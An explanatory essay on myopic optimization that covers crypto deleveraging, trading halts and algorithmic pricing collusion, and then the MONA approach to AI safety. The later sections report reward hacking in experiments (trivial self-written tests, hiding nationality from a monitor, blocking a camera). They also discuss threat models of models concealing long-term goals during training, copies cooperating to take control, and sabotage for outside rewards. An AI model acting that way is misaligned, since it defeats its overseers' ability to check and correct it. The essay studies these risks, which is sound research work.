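In that case an exchange can turn to automatic deleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes as a fixed rule that takes profits from winning positions to cover a shortfall. Suppose, in the example, that nobody will buy C's position above 80 dollars. At that price C would lose 2,000 dollars, which is 200 more than C's deposit. A fourth trader, D, has bet on a falling price and would gain 2,000 dollars at 80. The exchange closes C's position against D's at 82, where C's loss equals the 1,800-dollar deposit. D receives 1,800 dollars instead of 2,000, and the exchange stays solvent.

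Deleveraging puts no contracts on the open market, so it can stop a chain of forced sales. But if D placed the bet to protect coins held elsewhere, closing it exposes D to further falls, and D may sell the coins. *Autodeleveraging* calls the procedure a last resort and compares the exchange to a clearing house, which guarantees trades in traditional futures markets. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* explains that crypto exchanges need an automatic rule because they often can't recover money later from customers who hold their own assets.

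On October 10 several large exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging. The best figures are for Hyperliquid. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that it closed 2.05 billion dollars of positions this way that day, many of them between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, and identifies three waves in those minutes. The first, of 177 million dollars, fell mainly on small coins, and the third, of 387 million, on large ones such as Ether, Solana and Bitcoin. Several thinly traded coins lost more than half their value that day, while the three large ones fell by roughly 10% to 20%. This fits the three-account example, since a forced sale of a given size moves the price more when there are fewer buyers, but bad news can also hit small coins harder.

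### News or forced selling?

Unlike the 2010 crash, the October 2025 crash had an outside trigger. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes and dates the start of the October crash to 20:50, the end of its steepest one-hour fall. It classifies the crash as externally triggered and notes that it followed abrupt news about tariffs. The classification is based on how prices behaved beforehand, and the study warns against treating it as proof of a cause. A crash in April 2025 also followed tariff news, but its prices moved in the pattern of a crash that builds up within the market.

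The study describes the forced selling as subcritical, which means that each forced sale leads on average to less than one more. That may sound reassuring, but the total can still be large. If each dollar of forced sales leads to another 80 cents, the sum is

*1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5*

so the initial dollar ends as five. (The 80 cents is an invented figure.) The selling program of 2010 had the same mathematics. With *m* = 6, each contract traded led to 0.54 more in the next minute, which is why volume roughly doubled and then leveled off. Neither case needs a runaway process to do serious damage.

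Nobody outside the exchanges can estimate with much confidence how far prices would have fallen on the news alone. Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) infers forced sales there from their effects, such as the number of contracts still open, and cautions that these are substitutes for direct measurement. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* uses a record of individual trades that begins in May 2025, so October is the only one of the seven crashes in which it could measure forced sales directly.

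*Where does the criticality live?* also calls October 2025 a "collateral-depeg" crash. Some traders had deposited tokens that were supposed to hold a steady value against another asset, and those tokens fell against it. A drop in the value of a trader's deposit can also trigger a forced sale. In the example, if A had deposited such a token and it lost half its value, A would be at the 500-dollar limit with the coin still at 100.

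### Trading halts

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically after a large price move. The one that paused E-mini trading in 2010 had a more specific trigger, a chain of stop-loss orders that would have moved the price more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price.

The case for such pauses relies heavily on that five-second halt. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate for the exchange that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group attributes the rise to the pause, which it says gave buyers time to enter orders. The 2014 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper recommends more use of short pauses because, without one, the fastest traders compete to sell ahead of everyone else, whereas an auction makes them all commit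 their orders at the same time. A pause also interrupts the volume loop, since a program that sells 9% of recent volume has less volume to respond to after several seconds without trades.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the halt caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in the SPY fund started reaching the market later and later at about the time the crash began, so traders may have been reacting to old prices without knowing it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the halt, so we can't tell from this one event whether the halt or the labels caused the recovery. The halt may also have been necessary for the data to be corrected. Aldrich and colleagues describe their findings on the delay as preliminary.

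The halt did not protect the rest of the market. More than three minutes after the futures had started to recover, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. IFM (2011) also points out that the links between futures and stocks would have broken while the futures were not trading, the weakness that Menkveld and Yueshen blame for the crash. CME Group responded by asking for the same kind of pause in every market, and stock exchanges soon proposed one. Trading in an S&P 500 stock would stop everywhere for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10%, according to Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC.

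An approaching halt may also speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading stops for the day once the market has fallen 7%, and it has already fallen 6%. An investor who had planned to sell over the next two hours now risks being unable to sell that day, so she sells immediately and brings the halt closer. A program that optimizes only for the next minute would not sell early for this reason, because the effect depends on looking ahead to the halt. A circuit breaker could therefore work better on myopic traders than on far-sighted ones.

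The best-known possible example of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, is from China in January 2016. A new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7 the market hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect, but bad news could also have caused it, and the two limits were unusually close together. In March 2020, American stocks triggered a 15-minute halt at 7% on four days but did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of them.

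Halts are harder to use in crypto markets because no circuit breaker covers all exchanges. If the exchange in the three-account example pauses at 95 dollars to avoid selling A's position, and the price elsewhere falls to 88, A loses 1,200 dollars against a deposit of 1,000, and the exchange has to cover the remaining 200. An exchange that pauses alone prevents one forced sale but risks a loss like this, so it has good reason to keep selling unless the others also stop.

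## Pricing algorithms: a case where foresight can cause the harm

Petrol stations, hotels and online shops increasingly let software set their prices. If each seller keeps its price high because it expects rivals to retaliate against a cut, buyers pay more than they would under competition. Economists call this collusion, and it depends on foresight. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a seller that ignores the future, so short-sightedness should protect buyers here.

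Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sellers each earn 10 dollars a day at a high price and 4 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other for a day earns 14 that day. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, the first seller has gained 4 dollars once and loses 6 on every later day. With discount factor *γ*, keeping the price high pays if

*6γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 4*

which means that *γ* must be at least 0.4. A myopic seller, with *γ* = 0, always cuts. A milder threat requires more patience: if the retaliation lasts only one day, the loss is 6*γ* and *γ* must be at least two thirds.

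Competition law offers buyers little protection if software learns to do this unaided. Authorities look for explicit communication between companies, and in most countries a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover retaliation by trial and error. Two programs sold similar products and chose their prices simultaneously, period after period, from a list of 15. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous period. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates *Q(s,a)*, each one the total discounted profit expected from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After every period,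 a program updates the one entry it has just used:

*Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]*

Here *r* is the period's profit, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is over the prices *a′* available in that situation, and *α* sets how fast new results replace old ones. The programs charged random prices at first and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

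To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit *π* with two benchmarks:

*Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)*

The competitive profit *πᴺ* is what each seller earns when each maximizes its own profit in a single period, and *πᴹ* is what each earns when they price like a monopoly. With *γ* = 0.95, *Δ* was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. It was 85% in the main experiment and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

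In many sessions, both programs settled on a price of 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make. The experiment's demand formula implies that cutting to about 1.60 would have raised a seller's profit that period by roughly 10%. Calvano and colleagues investigated why neither program did this by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, however large the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and across all sessions such cuts were unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

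The drop to 1.54 does not prove a threat. According to the critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), some of the "punishment" in such experiments appears to serve immediate profit more than it protects a cartel. The demand formula supports this, since a myopic seller that expected its rival's cut to continue would have chosen a price between about 1.46 and 1.59, depending on the size of the cut. The better evidence of foresight is that both programs passed up the 10% and stopped doing so when they gave the future less weight.

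When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, *Δ* fell from over 80% to 16%. The 16% overstates the remaining collusion, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list would alone give about 12%. Programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate, also ended close to competitive prices.

At discount factors below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the learning rule. The program gives new profits a relative weight of about *α*(1 − *γ*) in its estimates, so it reacts more strongly to each result when the discount factor *γ* is lower. With *α* = 0.15, the weight is 0.0075 at *γ* = 0.95 and 0.15 at *γ* = 0. A program that reacts so strongly learns badly while its rival is still trying random prices.

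### Myopic sellers that never learn to undercut

In other experiments, bad learning alone produced prices near the monopoly level. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, used sellers that had no memory and ignored future profit. Two sellers offered identical products that cost 2 dollars to make. Buyers would pay up to 10 dollars for one unit and bought from the cheaper seller. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the sale. Competition should push the price down to just over 2 dollars.

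Each program kept a profit estimate for each of 100 prices and always charged the price with the highest estimate. After each period, one version updated only the estimate for the price it had charged. The other used the rival's price to calculate what every price would have earned, and updated all 100 estimates. Each update moved an estimate a tenth of the way toward the observed or calculated profit. With full updating, every run reached a price of $2.13 within about 105 periods. When the programs updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, the median final price was $8.34 and the lowest was $5.06.

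The programs reach high prices by trial and error. Each starts with estimates above what any price can earn, so it tries one price after another, lowering its estimate whenever a price earns less than expected. A price that the rival undercuts earns nothing, so its estimate falls. If both programs later charge 8 dollars at the same time, each earns 3 dollars, half of the 6-dollar margin. Both stay at 8 dollars if their estimates for all other prices have already fallen below 3 dollars.

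Charging $7.90 would win the whole sale and earn $5.90, but the program's profit estimate for that price may be only $2, left over from periods when the rival charged less. The program can't correct this estimate if it never charges $7.90. With full updating, the estimate rises from $2 to $2.39, then $2.74, then $3.06, and the program cuts its price after three periods. The programs could also get stuck at $4, where each earns $1, but this is harder to reach because every other estimate would first have to fall below $1. This difference helps explain why prices tend to end high.

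Asker and colleagues prove that when sellers give no weight to the future, full updating can settle only at a competitive outcome, while the narrower rule can settle at any price on the list. Adding sellers reduced the share of runs that ended above the competitive price, from 100% with two sellers to 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. In a second market model, 60.6% of runs still ended above the competitive price with six sellers.

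These results seem to conflict with those of Calvano and colleagues, whose myopic programs ended near competitive prices even though they also updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. This is probably because those programs had far fewer prices to learn about and tried each one about 20 times at random in every situation. But when Asker and colleagues added random trials, prices fell only a little. Prices fell much more when the programs were given the fact that raising a price never increases sales, which let them correct some of their estimates for prices they had not charged.

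Foresight still raised prices in some of these tests. When the fully updating programs valued future profit and remembered past prices, their prices also settled above the competitive level, though well below those of the programs that updated one price at a time. Threats of retaliation explain only part of the increase, because prices also stayed high when the programs had no memory and could not retaliate.

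### Price experiments that move together

Sellers can also reach high prices if they ignore each other completely. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in a different paper titled *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied software that experiments with prices as if its owner had no competitors. For each price, it adds a bonus to the average profit so far, and it charges the price with the highest total:

*average profit + √(2 ln t / n)*

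where *t* is the current period and *n* is the number of times the software has charged that price. The bonus makes it retry prices it has rarely used.

In their simulated market, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If sellers could choose only between those two, one seller's profit would be:

| | Rival charges 0.80 | Rival charges 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0.192 | 0 |
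| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.144 |

Charging 0.40 earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose both programs try 0.80 in the first period and 0.40 in the second. Each records a profit of 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. Because their records are identical, they make the same choice in every later period. They compare "both high" with "both low" and never observe that cutting alone would earn 0.240. If they start with opposite prices, their records also match after two periods, and the misleading comparison soon dominates. Hansen and colleagues prove that without random noise in demand, both programs end up charging the high price almost all the time.

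Noise breaks the pattern by giving the two programs different records, so they start trying different prices. In simulations with 91 possible prices, the median price was 0.47 when the noise was ten times as large as the signal and 0.75 when the signal was ten times as large as the noise. Deliberate randomness also breaks the pattern. When the software picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average, prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

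This software experiments now to earn more later, so it is not myopic. But shortening its horizon would not correct the error, because a seller that cared only about the current period and had recorded 0.192 and 0.144 would also choose the high price.

Amazon prices show some sign of this pattern. Among 830 best-selling products, the top two sellers' prices tended to be either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Correlations and relative prices were higher where demand seemed steadier, judging by how regularly new reviews appeared. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism is the cause, because they could not observe the sellers' software, costs or demand.

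Even a seller that charges random prices can lead its rival to price high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) analyzes a market in which the first seller uses a program that eventually earns about as much as the best fixed price would. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, buyers pay up to 1 dollar, and the second seller picks a price at random between 0 and 1. The first seller wins the sale at price *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average and does best at 50 cents. Buyers then pay 37.5 cents on average, although competition would have brought the price to about zero. The second seller's prices do not depend on what the first one does, so they contain no threat. The paper also finds a pair of strategies of these two kinds that produces near-monopoly prices, where neither seller could earn more by switching to another pricing algorithm.

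### Speed and realism

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) argues that there is no evidence real sellers commonly use it. Q-learning is also slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods in a typical setting, or eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and training the programs in simulations first helps somewhat. When the researchers gave trained programs new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

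Newer methods have weakened the objection about speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that programs that maximize their average long-run profit can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months if each period lasts five minutes. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned retaliation strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, when prices were high without effective retaliation, the gain from a price cut was typically only on the order of hundredths of a percent.

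A company may not need pricing software that learns while in use. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Q-learning is too slow for live markets, but firms can explicitly program the strategy it arrives at. In the paper's experiment, that strategy was to cooperate with a cooperative rival and punish a price cut for one period. The foresight is then in choosing the rule, which the program can carry out without looking ahead.

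### German petrol stations

The best field evidence is from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report price changes immediately to a public database, so software can easily track competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to others. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, report that about 20% of stations showed at least two such changes within four weeks.

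Stations that do well might also be more likely to buy software, so the study used adoption across a station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the rise was almost 40% compared with areas where none did. After adoption, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. In an earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted.

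This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how far ahead the software looked. Matching every price cut deters rivals from undercutting, but a myopic program might also match a cut just to keep today's customers. The year's delay suggests that the software was learning, which fits both far-sighted retaliation and the incomplete learning in Asker and colleagues' experiments. The explanation that the software ignored rivals fits less well, because the stations responded to each other's prices.

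Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that retaliate against price cuts. Such a test would catch strategies that need foresight, but it could miss sellers whose prices are high because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

### The 23-million-dollar book

Much simpler pricing rules that involve no learning can also fail. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book, on Amazon for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The seller profnath was setting its price at 0.9983 times that of a second seller, bordeebook, which was setting its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

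Either rule is harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. If that price is 40 dollars, the first seller charges 39.93 and the second 50.82. Together, however, they form a loop. Let the first seller's multiplier be *a* and the second's *b*. Each time both have updated, the second seller's price has grown by a factor of *ab*, so after *n* rounds

*price = (ab)ⁿ · starting price*

The price shrinks toward zero if *ab* is below one and grows without limit if it is above one. Here *ab* = 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so each round added almost 27%. In ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from $2,198,177.95 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Reaching that peak from $35.54 would have taken about 56 rounds.

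The rival charged 0.9983 times the second seller's price, so any markup above about 0.17% by the second seller was enough to make the price grow. The selling program in the 2010 stock market crash had a similar tipping point.

Neither rule looked ahead or measured profit, but stopping the loop didn't require a longer horizon. A myopic program that estimated even one day's sales would have predicted no buyers at 1.7 million dollars and lowered the price. A price ceiling or a person checking the listings would also have stopped the loop.

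### How short the horizon has to be

Making every seller myopic would therefore remove the high prices that depend on fear of later retaliation, though this depends on how quickly rivals respond. It would not remove high prices caused by incomplete learning or matching experiments, or stop a runaway loop between fixed pricing rules.

In the example at the start, a seller earned 14 dollars by undercutting for a full day. Suppose instead that the stores are open for 12 hours and the rival's software responds after one hour by cutting both sellers' earnings to the competitive rate. The seller that cut its price earns

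*14 × 1/12 + 4 × 11/12 = 4.83 dollars*

that day, less than the 10 dollars it would have earned by keeping its price high. A program that maximizes each day's profit and gives no weight to tomorrow will leave the price alone, because the retaliation arrives within the day it counts. With these numbers, undercutting pays only if the rival takes more than 60% of the day to respond. Fast pricing software can thus restore the threat even among sellers with a discount factor of zero, unless the period they optimize is shorter still.

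## Myopic training as a safety method: the MONA experiments

Sellers that ignore the future aren't deterred by the threat of later retaliation, so they lose that reason to keep prices high. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same principle to prevent worse behavior. They worry that an AI system might deceive its developers, gather resources or tamper with its own evaluation because doing so would benefit it later.

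Each of these plans costs something now. A system that hides its real aims during testing has to put off pursuing them. Money or computing power is of no use until the system spends it, and blocking a sensor earns nothing until the system does something that the sensor would have caught. If a plan costs *c* now and brings a gain of *G* after *k* periods, an optimizer with discount factor *γ* carries it out only if

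*γᵏ · G > c*

With *γ* = 0, the left side is zero, so no later gain can outweigh any loss today. This holds no matter how intelligent the system is or how well it could have hidden the plan.

The argument is attractive mainly because it does not depend on anyone noticing the system's plan. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Developers usually deal with this by spotting it and changing the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that to stop working once systems find strategies that people cannot follow. They cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players until they understood its strength after the game. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that scores well may be brilliant or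 may exploit a flaw in the reward, and an overseer who cannot follow it may be unable to tell which.

Penalizing behavior that a monitor catches can make things worse, because the system may learn to hide the behavior from the monitor instead of stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

### An overseer's forecast in place of future reward

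A purely myopic system would be useless for most work, since the early steps of a long task often earn nothing by themselves. The method that Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), gets around this by having an overseer judge each step. The agent picks the action that maximizes

*r(s,a) + A(s,a)*

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The approval takes the place of the continuation value in an ordinary optimizer's objective. An ordinary agent estimates the continuation value from what happened after its earlier actions, so it can learn a strategy that nobody understands as long as the strategy ended in high reward. A MONA agent gets credit only for steps that look useful to the overseer, who must not base the approval on the observed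 results. The ramping products in electricity markets similarly add an outside estimate of future needs to a one-period calculation.

In principle, a MONA agent can still follow the best possible strategy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does so if the approval equals the continuation value under that strategy. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step.

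The MONA paper makes the safety argument precise with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two scores and the immediate result of its action, but no later state or reward.

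The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from what the objective leaves out. The theorem also shows the remaining danger, which is that a MONA agent still gains by making the overseer think too well of its current step. To illustrate how hard this is to prevent, *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer may find the novel persuasive and approve it after reading it, but can't predict what publishing it would do without reading it.

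### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings that each allowed a multi-step hack, meaning one that needs at least two steps to work. Both methods used the same feedback, but ordinary training also credited early steps with rewards that came later.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a second copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward based on the share of these tests that the program passed. Neither score measured whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer because it was already good at such problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve.

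After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it switched to programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The results were similar across ten runs of each method.

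Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training. Under ordinary training, an easy test earned extra credit because it made the next step easier to pass, while under MONA it earned no more than a demanding one. The MONA agent also had no incentive to write thorough tests, since the score did not measure coverage. Its tests were more varied mainly because training did not push it away from the kinds of tests the model already tended to write.

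In the second experiment, researchers asked a model to summarize loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide each case from its summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. The ordinary agent learned to let nationality influence its decisions without alerting the monitor. The MONA agent did not, and its decisions scored about as well as possible without that information.

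The third experiment used a much simpler agent on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. It could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both. The researchers could vary the horizon directly in this experiment. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with accurate approval, delivered one box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

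When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent started to cheat. The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the behavior. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

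These experiments support the theorem well but are less informative about how MONA would work in practice. In the grid experiment, the researchers computed the approval from a strategy that already behaved as they wanted. A real overseer would have to give approval on tasks where nobody has worked out the right answer.

### When the overseer looks at results

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by observing outcomes. To score a summary, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The agent still optimized a single step, but it learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to take nationality into account. The hack returned because, when a reward depends on later results, optimizing the immediate step also means optimizing those results.

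They describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer scores a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how useful it would be if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses good steps whose point the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed and report only a high score |
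| Finishes the task and scores the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish in the real world | The same as ordinary training |

The safety of MONA thus depends on the overseer's independence from results, which is also what limits the overseer's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as a program that recognizes the expected tests and returns memorized answers. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, and even a single step by a very capable system might be too hard to judge. An agent trained with MONA would also rarely discover a move like AlphaGo's, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it. The agent can still stumble into a long hack if the first part happens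 to earn reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it would probably reduce performance and developers could still catch and fix those systems' hacks.

Later work has added little experimental evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that myopic training reduces performance and that a highly powerful agent could still exploit an overseer's approval. It says the method should nonetheless leave much less room for hacking, and that overseers might be able to give good approval feedback even to superhuman systems.

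The most direct follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), replaced the perfect approval in the grid experiment with approval from two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behavior, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between them. The best calibrated version never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, MONA with perfect approval completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time, while ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases.

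The absence of hacking in this follow-up is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails at blocking cameras. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could have produced a competent and safe agent, or brought the hacking back.

### Short-sighted training, long-term goals

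The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained system pursues. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the reward given in training from the utility an agent internally tries to maximize, and myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training may lead to myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model has acquired a goal that reaches years ahead and can predict that its developers will change it if it scores poorly. Its best plan is to earn a high reward on every step until training ends. Until then it behaves exactly like a model that pursues only the current reward, so training has nothing to correct.

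Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and note that Richard Ngo criticized myopic training on similar grounds in 2020. They also note that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Training a model on an overseer's approval may even encourage long-term goals. In *Two concepts of an episode*, part of his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that look good for long-term profit. The model might learn to seek the overseer's approval. But if the overseer judges actions well enough, the highest-scoring behavior may be to pursue long-term profit itself. Carlsmith concludes that goals extending beyond the episode are more likely when training uses long episodes, or short ones designed to produce long-term optimization.

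This is a serious problem for MONA because a better overseer makes it worse. A model that pursues approval and a model that pursues profit act differently only where the overseer is mistaken about profit. Training favors the approval-seeking model in those cases, so the fewer mistakes the overseer makes, the less often training distinguishes between the two.

OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If models do care about reward, they may differ in how much of it they care about. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, an essay from March 2026, distinguishes models that want reward only in the current training episode from those that also want it for other copies of themselves or for later episodes. The second kind is much more dangerous, because copies could cooperate to take control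 and would have a reason to hide anything that might stop developers from deploying them.

For near-future reward-seeking models, the essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance of the first kind and a 45% chance of the second, including 25% for models that would also hide their aims to keep training from changing them. Training may favor the narrower aim because a model scores lower when it sacrifices reward now to help another copy. That pressure exists only if episodes affect one another during training, and the essay argues that current methods largely prevent this. These are one essay's guesses, but they suggest that myopic training falls well short of a guarantee.

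### Selection over many episodes

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. Designers who want a myopic agent hope it will press the button, because an agent that refrains is giving up reward now to get more later. Deceiving developers during training would require the same kind of trade.

Training that scores each episode separately favors pressing. But developers often train several versions, compare the results and continue with the best. Suppose they compare two agents after 50 episodes. The agent that always presses has gained 50 points in total and lost 10 in each of the 49 episodes after the first, which leaves it at −440. The agent that never presses has zero, so the comparison favors it, even though every update within an episode pushed toward pressing.

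David Krueger and co-authors tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They rewarded learners only for immediate results, but added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In some experiments, the learners began giving up immediate reward for later gains. Some learners trained with Q-learning, the method used in many of the pricing experiments, did so even without an outer loop.

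Krueger and co-authors proposed moving learners between environments so that a learner doesn't benefit later from its own restraint. This is practical in a laboratory but harder once a system is in use. A company that keeps whichever version did best over a quarter is also running an outer loop, although it chooses among few versions and the selection pressure may be weak. Developers who want a myopic system therefore have to watch how they choose between models as well as how they train each one.

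### Cooperation with earlier and later copies

Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refrain from pressing. It could reason that the agent in the previous episode was nearly identical and faced the same choice, so it probably did whatever this one is about to do. If this agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the result is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and the result is zero. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better.

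Many decision theorists would reject the reasoning because the decision can't change what the predecessor did. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends pressing. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes building agents that reason this way and never cooperate with copies of themselves. But it warns that such agents would have a reason to turn themselves into a different kind of agent, because agents that cooperate across time get more reward.

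Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In another version, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on, and expects its copies to choose as it does, should not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. A model that can't tell whether it is still in training is in a worryingly similar position.

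Ordinary training is a fairly good defense while it lasts. An agent that refrains from pressing loses a point in that episode, so updates based on single episodes push it toward pressing, whatever its reasons for refraining. That pressure stops when training ends. Training may also never have corrected the reasoning of a model that rarely faced such choices.

In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which concerns rewards that come from outside the training process. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seekers in a wider group of AIs that seek influence through being deployed, or something that leads closely to it. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that outsiders could manipulate such systems because many take few resources to satisfy, and that incentives might work even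 if nobody breaks into the AI project.

A hypothetical case shows why a short horizon may not prevent this. A model earns 1 point for doing its job properly. It believes that someone will later recreate the same episode nine times and give 5 points for sabotage in each copy, and it can't tell the original from the copies. It therefore sees a one in ten chance that it is in the original, and expects 0.1 points from working properly and 4.5 from sabotage. Both rewards would arrive within the episode, so a discount factor of zero makes no difference. The example's weakness is that it depends on what the model believes. A model that dismissed such promises, or that could recognize the original, would do its job.

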